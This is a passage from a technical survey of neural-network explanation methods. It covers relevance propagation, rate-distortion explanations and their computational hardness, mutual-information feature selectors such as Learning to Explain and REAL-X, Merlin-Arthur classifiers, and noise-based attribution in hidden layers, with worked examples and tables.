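| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The zeros come from normalisation steps without a rule, as explained above, and nobody would notice them from the maps. But HiLRP's own totals are between 0.13 and 0.77 of the score. Nishankar and colleagues prove conservation for the tokens inside the network and attribute the loss to the LRP-γ rule in the layers that read the pixels. A pixel map that accounts for 13% of the score is still not a decomposition of it. The location scores are not very demanding either, since the objects are large and central. A fixed blob in the middle of the image beat every method on two other measures of localisation.

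The figures of 0.29 and 0.82 are therefore weak grounds for preferring CP-LRP. CP-LRP retains more relevance because it never propagates any into the softmax, and some of the relevance that AttnLRP loses there may be relevance that should not have been assigned to the logits, as in the example with equal values. Better localisation is also weak evidence for AttnLRP, as it was for the z⁺ rule.

### Finding circuits in language models

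For hidden components, researchers can check an attribution directly, by changing the component and running the rest of the network. Activation patching does this to find circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. It takes two prompts, replaces one component's activation on the original prompt with its activation on the other, and records the change in the output. This requires a separate run for every component, so a cheaper method called attribution patching estimates the change from the gradient:

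(n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

Here n(x) and n(x′) are the component's activations on the two prompts, and L is the output of interest. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the derivative with the coefficient by which LRP multiplies the activation to get the component's relevance. It holds the attention weights fixed, as in CP-LRP, but uses AttnLRP's equal division for the multiplicative gates that some models have outside their attention layers. It still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

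They tested the method on sentences such as "When Ben and Anna went to the park, Ben gave a ball to", where the model should continue with "Anna". The second prompt in each pair swaps the two names' roles. On 100 such pairs, they compared both estimates with the results of activation patching. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. They tested eight models in total, from four families and with up to 7 billion parameters, and RelP also did better across the others. The gains were largest in the feed-forward layers and in the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output.

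This is stronger evidence for the LRP coefficients than a plausible heatmap, because the comparison is with actual interventions on the same network. However, it covers only one simple task, and a high correlation over many components still allows large errors for some of them. It also does not support conservation. RelP multiplies the coefficients by a difference between two activations, so its results have no fixed total to conserve.

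Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also looked for the circuit behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuits found with RelP were about as faithful to the model's behaviour as those found with integrated gradients, and RelP needs only one gradient evaluation instead of many.

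## Rate-distortion explanations: the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output

Integrated gradients, Shapley values and relevance propagation all divide the score among the features. A rate-distortion explanation (RDE) instead selects a small set of features that is enough to keep the score nearly constant.

To make this precise, Macdonald and colleagues choose a reference distribution and a set S of features to keep. They then build a random input y, which has the actual values xᵢ for the features in S and random values from the reference distribution for all the others. The distortion of S is

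D(S) = E[½(f(x) − f(y))²]

and the rate-distortion function gives the size of the smallest set whose distortion is at most ε:

R(ε) = min{|S| : D(S) ≤ ε}

The terms "rate" and "distortion" come from the theory of lossy compression, where the rate is the amount of data and the distortion is the error after decompression. Here the set S is the compressed input and the distortion is the change in the score, so the rest of the picture can be replaced with noise as long as the score stays about the same. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a photograph that a network classifies as a monkey. She may send Bob only a limited number of its pixels, and Bob fills in the rest at random before he runs the same network. Alice does best if she sends the pixels that mattered most for "monkey".

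In the running example, let the reference distribution be uniform on the unit square. The score at (1, 0.5) is 1. If we keep x₂ = 0.5 and draw x₁ at random, the score falls short of 1 by 0.5 − x₁ whenever x₁ is below 0.5, so

D({x₂}) = ½ ∫₀^0.5 (0.5 − t)² dt = 1/48

The same calculation for the other sets gives:

| Features kept | Distortion at (1, 0.5) | Distortion at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/24 | 1/24 |
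| x₂ | 1/48 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

At (1, 0.5), x₁ alone fixes the score, so {x₁} is the explanation for any ε below 1/48. If we tolerate a distortion between 1/48 and 1/24, {x₂} qualifies as well. At (1, 1), either feature alone is enough, and the definition doesn't favor either. Leave-one-out scores are both 0 at this input, which could suggest that neither feature matters. RDE has the opposite weakness, since it returns only one of the two.

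### Relevant sets for yes/no functions

The theory is simplest when every feature and the output are either 0 or 1, and the random values are fair coin flips. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set S δ-relevant if

P(f(y) = f(x)) ≥ δ

where y keeps the features in S, as before. A changed output contributes ½ to the distortion and an unchanged one contributes nothing, so S is δ-relevant exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2.

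One of their examples is the function "(x₁ and x₂) or not x₃", which outputs 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). Keeping x₁ and x₂ guarantees this output. If we keep nothing, the output is still 1 with probability 5/8. If we keep only x₃ = 1, the probability falls to 1/4, because the output is then 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Keeping more of the input can therefore make the original output less likely.

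This makes the obvious search method fail, which starts with all the features and drops them one at a time as long as the set stays δ-relevant. Suppose a function of ten features returns 0 if exactly one feature is 0, and 1 otherwise. At the input with ten ones, freeing any single feature changes the output half the time, so with δ = 0.95 the search stops immediately and returns all ten features. But if we free all ten at once, the output is 1 with probability 1 − 10/1024, or about 0.99, so the smallest 0.95-relevant set is empty.

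### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Checking every possibility is infeasible even for inputs of moderate size. With 100 features, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of size 10, and each leaves about 10²⁷ ways to fill in the other 90 features. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for every δ with ½ ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of size at most k exists is NP^PP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the complexity class NP^PP.

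The class NP^PP combines the difficulties of NP and PP. NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, even if finding one may take very long, as with a large sudoku. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of an enormous number of cases have some property. A problem is in NP^PP if a proposed solution could be checked quickly using a machine that solves PP problems instantly. Here the proposed solution is a set S, and checking it means counting how many of the possible fillings preserve the output. Complexity theorists assume that NP^PP is much harder than either NP or PP.

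To prove completeness, Wäldchen and colleagues start from a known NP^PP-complete problem: deciding whether the first k variables of a formula can be set so that most settings of the remaining variables make it true. In a relevance problem, we can only keep or free the values in the given input, so they give each of the k variables a twin. The original is 0 in the input and the twin is 1, so keeping the original in effect sets the variable to 0, and keeping the twin sets it to 1. Extra terms in the formula make it useless to keep both.

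The counting is less of an obstacle than it seems, because one can estimate a probability by sampling. If we don't mind confusing a set that preserves the output 90% of the time with one that does so 80% of the time, 220 random fillings give the right answer with probability at least 2/3, and more samples reduce the error further. The search over sets remains. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that even with this tolerance, and for any α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of

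d^(1−α)

of the smallest size, unless P = NP. Returning all d features is always within a factor of d, so the theorem leaves almost no room for a better guarantee.

The proof translates satisfiability, the standard hard problem in NP, into a relevance problem. Satisfiability asks whether any setting of yes/no variables makes a given formula true. Take a formula with ten variables and let δ = 0.9. We build a larger function with these features:

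- seven copies of each variable, where the formula receives a 1 for the variable only if all seven copies are 1
- 7,001 switches

The function returns 1 if the formula is true or if all the switches are on. The input to explain is all ones, so the switches make the output 1 whatever the formula is.

Suppose some setting makes the formula true. We keep the copies of the variables that are 1 in this setting, which takes at most 70 features. Each of the other variables becomes 1 only if seven coin flips all come up 1, which has probability 1/128. The formula therefore receives this setting with probability at least 1 − 10/128, or about 0.92, so these features form a 0.9-relevant set. If no setting makes the formula true, only the switches can produce a 1. Even one free switch turns the output to 0 half the time, so a 0.9-relevant set must contain all 7,001 switches.

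The smallest set has either at most 70 features or at least 7,001. An algorithm that always found a set within a factor of 100 of the smallest size could distinguish these two cases, and so solve satisfiability. Adding more switches makes the gap as large as the theorem requires.

These results apply to neural networks because ReLU neurons can compute logical operations. For inputs of 0 and 1, "x₁ and x₂" is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), "not x" is 1 − x, and "x₁ or x₂" is min(1, x₁ + x₂), the function in the running example. Macdonald and colleagues note that a network of constant depth and moderate size can represent the functions in the proofs.

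The proof uses an artificial network, with a satisfiability problem hidden behind 7,001 switches, that nobody would train in practice. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis covers the worst case, and that people regularly solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. If P ≠ NP, the theorem rules out an efficient method with a guarantee for every network. A heuristic may well find very small sets for an ordinary image classifier, but its users usually can't tell how much smaller the smallest set would be.

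Shapley values can use the same expected scores v(S) and are also hard to compute exactly. But a Shapley value is an average over sets, so random sampling can often approximate it, while RDE has to find one particular set.

### Sets that guarantee the output

With δ = 1, the output must stay the same however the other features are filled in. A set with this property is a prime-implicant explanation if removing any feature from it would break the property. The name comes from the term in logic for a minimal group of conditions that implies a result. Such a set is also called an "abductive explanation" or a "sufficient reason". *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes δ-relevant sets as a probabilistic generalisation of prime implicants. In their objection to Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang also use minimal sets of this kind to define logical relevance.

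The theorem on NP^PP excludes δ = 1 because checking a set then no longer involves counting. One filling of the remaining features that changes the output is enough to refute the set. At δ = 1, adding features to a set also preserves its guarantee, so we can find a prime implicant by dropping features one at a time, though it may not be the smallest one. For the function "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" and the input (1, 1, 1), a search that drops x₁ first ends at {x₂, x₃}, although {x₁} alone would guarantee the output.

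For neural networks, finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output is still extremely hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for both discrete and continuous inputs. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of questions of the form "is there a set such that every filling passes the test?" The paper proposes training networks to provide concise sufficient sets themselves.

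Guaranteed sets have a practical drawback too. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that critics find them excessively large, since the guarantee has to hold over the whole domain. In an image, "every filling" includes strange patterns that an adversary might choose to fool the network. Accepting a small probability of failure is a reasonable response, but it loses the property that made the step-by-step search work. For decision trees, which classify an input by a sequence of simple questions, an efficient algorithm finds a prime implicant. With δ below 1, finding even a set from which nothing can be removed becomes NP-hard, as Arenas and colleagues showed in 2022. (Trees do make the counting easy. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the question about a δ-relevant set of size k drops from NP^PP to NP.)

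Bassan and colleagues found that the difficulty largely disappears for a different question. Instead of explaining one input, they look for a set of features that is sufficient on average over all inputs. Group the inputs that agree on the features in S, and let p_c be the share of a group that the model assigns to class c. The chance that two random members of the group get the same class is

Σ_c p_c²

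and the average of this number over all groups measures how sufficient S is. Adding a feature to S splits the groups, and because squaring is a convex function, splitting can never lower the average. Dropping features one at a time therefore works again. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that one can evaluate quickly, including neural networks. With independent features, a greedy algorithm also comes within a constant factor of the smallest set.

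The same paper strengthens the negative result for single decisions by showing that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded approximation factor for neural networks or tree ensembles. This holds even if the dataset contains only one example, where there is nothing to average and the search alone makes the problem hard. The efficient algorithm isn't a substitute, because knowing which features a diagnostic model needs on average doesn't explain one patient's diagnosis.

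### Masks instead of sets

Macdonald and colleagues' practical algorithm replaces the set by a mask, a vector s with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The random input becomes a blend of the actual value and a random value nᵢ:

yᵢ = sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)nᵢ

A mask value of 1 keeps the feature and a value of 0 randomises it. The algorithm then uses gradient descent to minimise

D(s) + λ Σᵢ sᵢ

where the second term, an L1 penalty, charges λ for each unit of mask. The mask can't be negative, so RDE doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, only that the score depends on keeping it.

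For (1, 0.5) and λ = 0.02, the minimum is at s = (0.6, 0). The algorithm selects the right feature but keeps only 60% of it because of the penalty. With λ above 1/8, the mask is empty. The right λ depends on the data and the scale of the score. Macdonald and colleagues used 0.5 for the handwritten digits in MNIST and 0.05 for the photographs in STL-10, after tuning on one image from each.

The remaining problem is to compute the expected distortion quickly. It splits into two parts:

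D(s) = ½(f(x) − E[f(y)])² + ½ Var[f(y)]

so it is enough to know the mean and variance of the output. Sampling could estimate them, but Macdonald and colleagues use a method called assumed density filtering, which passes means and variances through the network layer by layer. At each layer it treats the incoming values as Gaussian. If they have means μᵢ and variances σᵢ² and are uncorrelated, the sum zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ + bⱼ has

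mean Σᵢ wᵢⱼμᵢ + bⱼ and variance Σᵢ wᵢⱼ²σᵢ²

Now write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of zⱼ, and let η = μ/σ. After the ReLU, the mean and variance are

m = σφ(η) + μΦ(η)

v = μσφ(η) + (σ² + μ²)Φ(η) − m²

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The result is no longer Gaussian, but the method treats it as a Gaussian with this mean and variance and continues with the next layer. The whole calculation is differentiable, so gradient descent can follow it.

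Neurons in the same layer are rarely uncorrelated, since they share inputs. A second version of the algorithm therefore also tracks covariances. It approximates the covariance matrix after a ReLU layer by multiplying each entry of the matrix before it by Φ(ηᵢ)Φ(ηⱼ). To save memory on large inputs, it stores only a low-rank factor of the matrix, with rank 30 in the experiments. The running example is small enough to keep everything, and the two versions give:

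| Features kept | True distortion | Variances only, A | Variances only, B | With covariances, A | With covariances, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0417 | 0.0417 | 0.1238 | 0.0341 | 0.0333 |
| x₂ | 0.0208 | 0.0208 | 0.0625 | 0.0170 | 0.0170 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0804 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

For implementation A, both versions are close to the exact distortion. For implementation B, the simpler version incorrectly gives {x₂} a lower distortion than {x₁}. When x₁ is 1, B's two hidden neurons both increase with x₂, and their effects on the output cancel. The simpler version omits this correlation and adds the neurons' variances. Tracking the covariances corrects the order. The exact distortion satisfies implementation invariance because it depends only on the function, but the simpler approximation does not.

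For a handwritten six, both versions highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. For a photograph of a dog, the version with covariances picked out finer details than the other, such as parts of the face. Macdonald and colleagues had modified the photograph classifier by replacing its max-pooling layers with averages, which are linear, and retraining it.

### A fixed budget of features

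Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta remove the need to tune λ by setting a budget k and minimising the distortion over all masks with

Σᵢ sᵢ ≤ k

They solve this with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956. Each step computes the derivatives of the distortion with respect to the mask and finds the allowed mask v that would reduce it most if the distortion were linear. This is easy, because v simply has a 1 for each of the k features with the most negative derivatives and a 0 elsewhere (if fewer than k derivatives are negative, the rest of the budget stays unused). The algorithm then moves part of the way towards v:

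s ← s + η(v − s)

The new mask lies between two allowed masks, so it never exceeds the budget. Here η is the step size, for example 1/√(t + 1) at step t.

For the input (1, 0.5), a budget of 1 and an empty starting mask, the derivatives are −1/8 for x₁ and −1/24 for x₂. So v = (1, 0), and the first two steps move the mask to (0.71, 0) and then (0.88, 0). Later steps approach (1, 0), which selects the set {x₁}, without the shrinkage that the penalty caused.

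A budget also makes it possible to compare explanations of different sizes. On both datasets, increasing the budget mostly added pixels to those already selected. In the photograph of a monkey, the explanation included parts of the face and body at small budgets, and more of the body and the tail at larger ones. This overlap is reassuring because the definition allows the best set of 100 pixels to contain none of the best 50.

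A mask that was good for one budget did worse at others, so Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta also propose two ways to rank the features. The first solves the problem for many budgets and averages the masks. For the photographs, they used 15 budgets between 2,000 and 50,000 of the 150,528 pixel values. The second optimises the ranking directly by minimising the average distortion over all budgets. It needs a matrix with one row and one column for every feature, which is manageable for the 784 pixels of a digit but would have over 22 billion entries for a photograph. The removal tests, which compare these rankings with those of other methods, measure almost the same quantity that RDE minimises.

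### Keeping wavelets instead of pixels

The smallest explanation also depends on what counts as a feature. At (0.2, 0.3) the score in the running example is 0.5, and neither feature alone fixes it. With a uniform reference, keeping x₁ leaves a distortion of 0.050 and keeping x₂ leaves 0.060. But if we describe the input by the sum and difference of x₁ and x₂, the sum alone fixes the score.

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, use this freedom for photographs. They write an image as x = g(h), where h is a list of coefficients in another representation, and mask the coefficients instead of the pixels. Their method, CartoonX, uses wavelets, in which each coefficient describes a horizontal, vertical or diagonal detail at one position and scale, or a part of the image at its coarsest resolution. Images with smooth areas and sharp edges, like cartoons,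 need only a few large wavelet coefficients, so the explanation is a simplified picture instead of scattered dots. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) calls the explanations from the pixel version "rough, jittery, and pixel-sparse".

CartoonX closely parallels wavelet-based image compression. Compression keeps the largest wavelet coefficients because they best preserve the picture's appearance, while CartoonX selects coefficients by how well they preserve the network's output.

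Kolek and colleagues estimate the distortion by sampling instead of assumed density filtering, so their method works for any differentiable model. They draw the random coefficients from a Gaussian with the mean and standard deviation of the image's own coefficients at the same scale. They also tried several measures of distortion, such as the squared change in the predicted class's probability, and found that the choice of measure had no significant effect on the explanations.

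They consider the pictures better suited than pixel maps to explaining image classifiers, and particularly informative for misclassified images. The pictures are easier to look at, but a small number of wavelets tends to produce a cartoon whatever the network does, so the smooth areas and clean edges come partly from the representation. The low distortion is better evidence, because it shows that the network gives nearly the same output when noise replaces everything left out of the simplified image.

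### The choice of random values

Distortion depends on the reference distribution. At the input (1, 0.5), if missing features are always set to 0, the distortion is 1/2 when no features are kept and 1/8 when only x₂ is kept. If they are always set to 1, the score stays at 1 even when no features are kept, so the smallest explanation is the empty set.

With a constant black reference, RDE has the same limitation as integrated gradients. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so keeping that pixel never reduces the distortion. This matters for digits, where the absence of ink in one place can distinguish a six from an eight. Macdonald and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing replacement values from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and variance of the training images, which sometimes puts ink in the gap. Pixels that are black in every training image still have no variance,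 so the mask can ignore them without increasing the distortion.

Replacing the unselected values with Gaussian noise again produces unrealistic inputs. If a photograph keeps only 2,000 of its pixel values and the rest are noise, the selected pixels could be the ones that prevent the noise from changing the network's output, instead of the ones the network uses in ordinary photographs.

Kolek and colleagues decided against filling the gaps with realistic content from a generative model. Suppose the generator has learned to add a car whenever an image contains a traffic light. The mask could then keep the traffic light and leave out the car, and the network would still recognise a car. The user couldn't tell whether the network ignores the car's pixels or the generator put them back. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta likewise warn that references which adapt to the data can hide a classifier's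 reasoning.

The choice between simple noise and realistic fillings is the same as that between marginal and conditional Shapley values. In the earlier example, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and the network uses only x₁, realistic fillings make {x₂} a perfect explanation. Simple noise is therefore better for finding which features the network uses, even though it creates unrealistic inputs.

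### Ties and local optima

A single decision can have many sufficient sets. If ten yes/no features are all 1 and the output is 1 whenever at least five of them are, fixing any five features guarantees the output, so there are 252 sufficient sets of five. An algorithm that returns one of these sets leaves out five features that are as important as the five it keeps, so a feature's absence from the set doesn't mean it is irrelevant.

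When there is such a tie, a continuous mask can keep part of each feature instead of all of one. At (1, 1), the masks (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have size 1 and distortion 0. For smaller sizes, the equal split is slightly better. At size 0.5, for example, the mask (0.25, 0.25) has a distortion of 0.0046, compared with 0.0052 for (0.5, 0). The relaxed problem therefore favours keeping a quarter of each feature, which shows that the features are interchangeable but doesn't identify a sufficient set.

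In the running example, the distortion is a convex function of the mask, so an optimiser can't get stuck, but for most networks it isn't convex. For example, a network with a single feature x could have the score |2x − 1|, which is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1 but falls to 0 at x = 0.5. If we explain x = 1 with a reference of 0, the best mask is 0, because replacing the feature with its reference leaves the score at 1. But with λ = 0.05, gradient descent from a mask of 0.8 settles at about 0.99, because slightly smaller masks give values of x between 0 and 1 that lower the score. Starting from a mask of 0.2, it reaches the correct answer.

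Macdonald and colleagues start every search from a constant mask of 0.2, and the Frank–Wolfe algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a point where small changes to the mask bring no improvement. Running the search from several starting masks would reveal some cases where it stops at such a point even though a better mask exists. Sampling the distortion of the final set directly shows whether the set is sufficient under the chosen reference, but not whether a smaller set exists.

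## Explanations based on mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the selected features reveal about the network's output across a population of inputs, whereas rate-distortion explanations measure how much the score of a single input changes when some of its features are randomized.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a random output Y measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

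H(Y) = −Σ_y P(y) log₂ P(y)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. The mutual information is the difference:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

It is never negative, and it is zero only if X and Y are independent.

For example, suppose the two features of the running example are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The output min(1, x₁ + x₂) is then "x₁ or x₂", which is 1 with probability 3/4, so H(Y) = 0.811 bits. The output is certain if x₁ is 1, and it equals x₂, a fair coin flip, if x₁ is 0. Knowing x₁ therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so I(X₁; Y) = 0.311 bits. The same holds for x₂. Together the features provide all 0.811 bits, more than the sum of their separate contributions, so mutual information doesn't simply divide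 among features.

Always choosing x₁ would not explain single decisions. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, let the choice depend on the input. A selector takes an input x and returns a set S of k features, and they look for the selector that maximises

I(X_S; Y)

where X_S stands for the selected features and Y for the output of the network to be explained. The user chooses k.

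### Training a selector

Chen and colleagues prove that the best selector chooses, for each input x, the set S that minimises

Σ_y P(y | x) log₂ (1 / P(y | x_S))

Here P(y | x) is the network's output, and P(y | x_S) is the average output over all inputs that match x on the features in S. The sum is the average number of bits needed to tell someone who sees only x_S what the network's output was. At the input (1, 0), the sum is 0 bits if S contains only x₁ and 1 bit if S contains only x₂, so the selector should choose x₁.

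For a real network, P(y | x_S) is too hard to compute. The method replaces it with a predictor Q, a second network that receives the input with all unselected features set to zero. For any Q,

I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) + E[log P(Y | X_S)] ≥ H(Y) + E[log Q(Y | X_S)]

because the gap between the two sides is the average relative entropy between P and Q, which can't be negative. H(Y) is fixed, so it is enough to train the selector and the predictor together to maximise E[log Q(Y | X_S)].

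Gradient descent can't follow an all-or-nothing choice of features, so training uses a smooth substitute called the Gumbel-softmax trick. The selector gives each feature a probability pᵢ. For each feature, the algorithm draws uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, sets Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and computes

Cᵢ = e^((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ e^((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

With a small τ (Chen and colleagues use 0.1), nearly all the weight falls on one feature, which is feature i with probability pᵢ. The algorithm draws k such weight vectors, takes each feature's largest weight across them, and multiplies the input by the result. After training, the k features with the highest scores form the explanation. Computing it takes one pass through the selector, whereas KernelSHAP needs thousands of evaluations of the network for each input.

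Chen and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies film reviews averaging 231 words. With only the ten selected words as input, the network made the same decision as for the full review in over 90% of cases. People who saw the ten words correctly guessed the network's decision for 84.4% of reviews, slightly more than the 83.3% reported for people who read the whole review. For images of the digits 3 and 8, four of 49 patches were enough to reproduce 95.8% of the network's decisions.

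These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because the selector receives the whole review before choosing words. If a review contains both praise and criticism and the network classifies it as positive, the selector can pick ten words of praise. A reader could then guess the classification from those words, even though the network may have based it on others.

### Answers encoded in the mask

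Training the predictor together with the selector creates a worse problem, because the selector can encode the output in its choice of feature. In the example with two coin flips, suppose that the selector shows x₁ whenever the output is 1 and x₂ whenever it is 0. At the input (0, 1) it shows x₁ = 0, which is evidence against the correct output of 1. But the predictor can learn to infer the output from which feature is shown. Its predictions are then perfect, and the bound reaches its maximum of 0.811 bits.

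The theorem about the best selector doesn't prevent this. Its proof uses the same P(y | x_S) for every selector, so it doesn't account for what the choice of S reveals, but nothing in training stops the predictor from using that information.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that the training objective favours this. The optimal solution selects at most one feature if the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and each selected feature incurs a penalty. When they trained the method of Chen and colleagues on all ten handwritten digits with k = 1, the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from a single pixel.

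Because of the same flaw, a selector can leave out features that act as switches. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain, where the level of troponin in the blood determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can show the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without ever showing troponin, because its choice of image already reveals which case applies. In three artificial datasets with such a switch, the method of Chen and colleagues selected the switch feature in only 24% to 62% of cases.

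The remedy is to train the predictor on random masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2, regardless of the input. These masks carry no information about the input, so the predictor can learn only from the feature values. Jethani and colleagues use such a predictor to test other selectors (EVAL-X) and to train their own (REAL-X). The table shows results on handwritten digits for these and other methods, including INVASE, which also trains the selector and predictor together.

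| Method | Accuracy with the method's own predictor | Accuracy with the independent predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to explain, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is about what guessing would achieve. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the method of Chen and colleagues, because Jethani and colleagues chose the smallest number of pixels that kept the accuracy within 5% of that of a predictor trained on whole images. This rule favors encoding, but a user who wanted a concise explanation might well apply it too.

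Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the explanations that four methods gave for 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the method of Chen and colleagues had 3.57.

The independent predictor also has a weakness. With 784 pixels, random masks nearly always keep between 340 and 440 of them, so the predictor has to extrapolate to the much smaller masks that make useful explanations. Jethani and colleagues found that it gave similar results to separate models trained for individual subsets. This is reassuring, but separate models can only be trained for a few subsets.

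### A cooperative and an adversarial selector

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) keeps the joint training but adds an opponent. Arthur is a classifier that sees only selected features. Merlin selects them to help Arthur find the correct class, and Morgana, the opponent, selects them to make Arthur choose a wrong one. Arthur isn't told who selected the features and may answer "don't know".

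Suppose Arthur has to distinguish boats from islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in both classes. Merlin could show the sea for boats and the sky for islands. But Morgana could then show the sky in a picture of a boat, and Arthur would answer "island". Arthur does best to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, which forces Merlin to show the boat or the island itself.

Two error rates on test data measure how well this works, each taken for the class where it is highest. ε_c is the share of inputs that Arthur fails to classify correctly from Merlin's features, and ε_s is the share for which Morgana succeeds. Wäldchen and colleagues call 1 − ε_c completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom. The hardness theorems rule out an efficient search with a general guarantee, so Wäldchen and colleagues train the networks with heuristics and check the error rates afterwards.

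The guarantee concerns precision. Take an input y, let Merlin select a feature from it, and look at all the inputs that contain this feature. The precision is the share of them that belong to the same class as y. If Pr is its average over all inputs y, then the average mutual information between a selected feature and the class is at least

H(c) − H_b(Pr), with H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

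where H(c) is the entropy of the class. This follows because H_b is concave, so the average entropy can't exceed the entropy at the average precision. The main theorem then bounds the precision:

Pr ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one, and α measures how well Morgana can find the features that Merlin uses, compared with Merlin himself. If Morgana is a weak opponent, a low ε_s means little, and α is small, which weakens the bound.

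The remaining number, κ, is the asymmetric feature correlation. Wäldchen and colleagues explain it with 14 pictures. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures that each show a different one of those fruits, and one picture of all six fish. If Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur can classify 12 of the 14 pictures correctly, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on the other two. Yet every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so no single feature carries any information about the class. Here κ is 6, because the fish are spread over six pictures in one class but appear together in one picture in the other.

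For two equally common classes, error rates of 5% and α = 1, the bounds are:

| κ | Average precision, at least | Information, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.31 bits |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.13 bits |
| 20 | 0.44 | no guarantee |

Nobody can compute κ for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it is at most the number of features in one input, but if any set of pixels counts as a feature, that number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. They therefore assume that κ and 1/α are small, and conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find and exploit a set of features with a large κ. The theorem also requires exactly two classes, a unique correct class for every input, and test data that represent the real distribution.

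The available evidence supports the assumption about κ and α, but only for small problems. For pairs of handwritten digits, Wäldchen and colleagues could estimate the precision directly because small features recur in several images. For example, one selected feature appeared in 13 images, all of them fours. The bound with this assumption was always below the measured precision, and far below it for very small masks.

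Wäldchen and colleagues showed the practical benefit with census data. They trained the system to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature per person, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana's influence on training, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of feature revealed the person's sex. With Morgana, Merlin showed the sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped this and reduced accuracy to 45%, which ended the discrimination. However, when the data included marital status and relationship, Merlin could communicate a person's sex through these correlated features.

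Adding an opponent doesn't ensure informative features in every arrangement. Wäldchen and colleagues construct an example in which Arthur sees Merlin's and Morgana's features together, as in a debate, and classifies perfectly even though no single feature is informative.

The guarantee is also an average over the data. By Markov's inequality, an average precision of 0.99 implies that at least 90% of inputs have a selected feature with a precision of 0.9 or more, but it doesn't identify these inputs. The guarantee applies to a classifier trained for this purpose, so someone who needs to explain an existing network would have to replace it with Arthur.

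### Noise in a hidden layer

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, use mutual information to explain an existing image classifier without changing its weights. They add noise to a hidden layer and measure how much information still has to pass through for the network to recognise the image. Let R be an activation in that layer, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the data. They replace it with

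Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. With λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and with λ = 0 only noise remains.

The amount of information that passes is I(R; Z), but this depends on the distribution P(Z) over all images, which is too hard to compute. Schulz and colleagues replace P(Z) with a simple distribution Q(Z), the same Gaussian as the noise, with all activations independent. For any Q,

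log [P(z | r)/P(z)] = log [P(z | r)/Q(z)] − log [P(z)/Q(z)]

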